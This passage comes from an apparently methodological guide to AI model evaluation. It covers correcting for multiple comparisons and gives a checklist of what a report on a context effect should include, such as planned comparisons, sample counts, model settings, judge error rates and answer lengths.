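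A correction for multiple tests only accounts for the comparisons that researchers include in it, so they need to list every comparison before seeing the data. The free Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and clustered comparisons and corrects for multiple tests.

### Reporting checklist

Official guidance covers only part of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends power analysis and checking automatic scores against human judgments, but excludes propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results. A report on a context effect should include:

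- the planned comparisons, any equivalence margin, and when the evaluators fixed them
- the numbers of probes, fillers, user histories and repeated answers, and which of these the interval treats as samples
- the full text of each context where privacy allows, with its length in tokens, number of turns and position
- the model version, temperature and reasoning setting
- the rate in each condition and the paired difference with its interval, for each model as well as on average
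- the odds ratio, and the share of answers that changed in each direction
- the difference between two runs of the same condition
- refusals, broken answers and exclusions in each condition
- the judge model, its prompt, what it could see, and its error rates in each condition
- the average length of the answers in each condition
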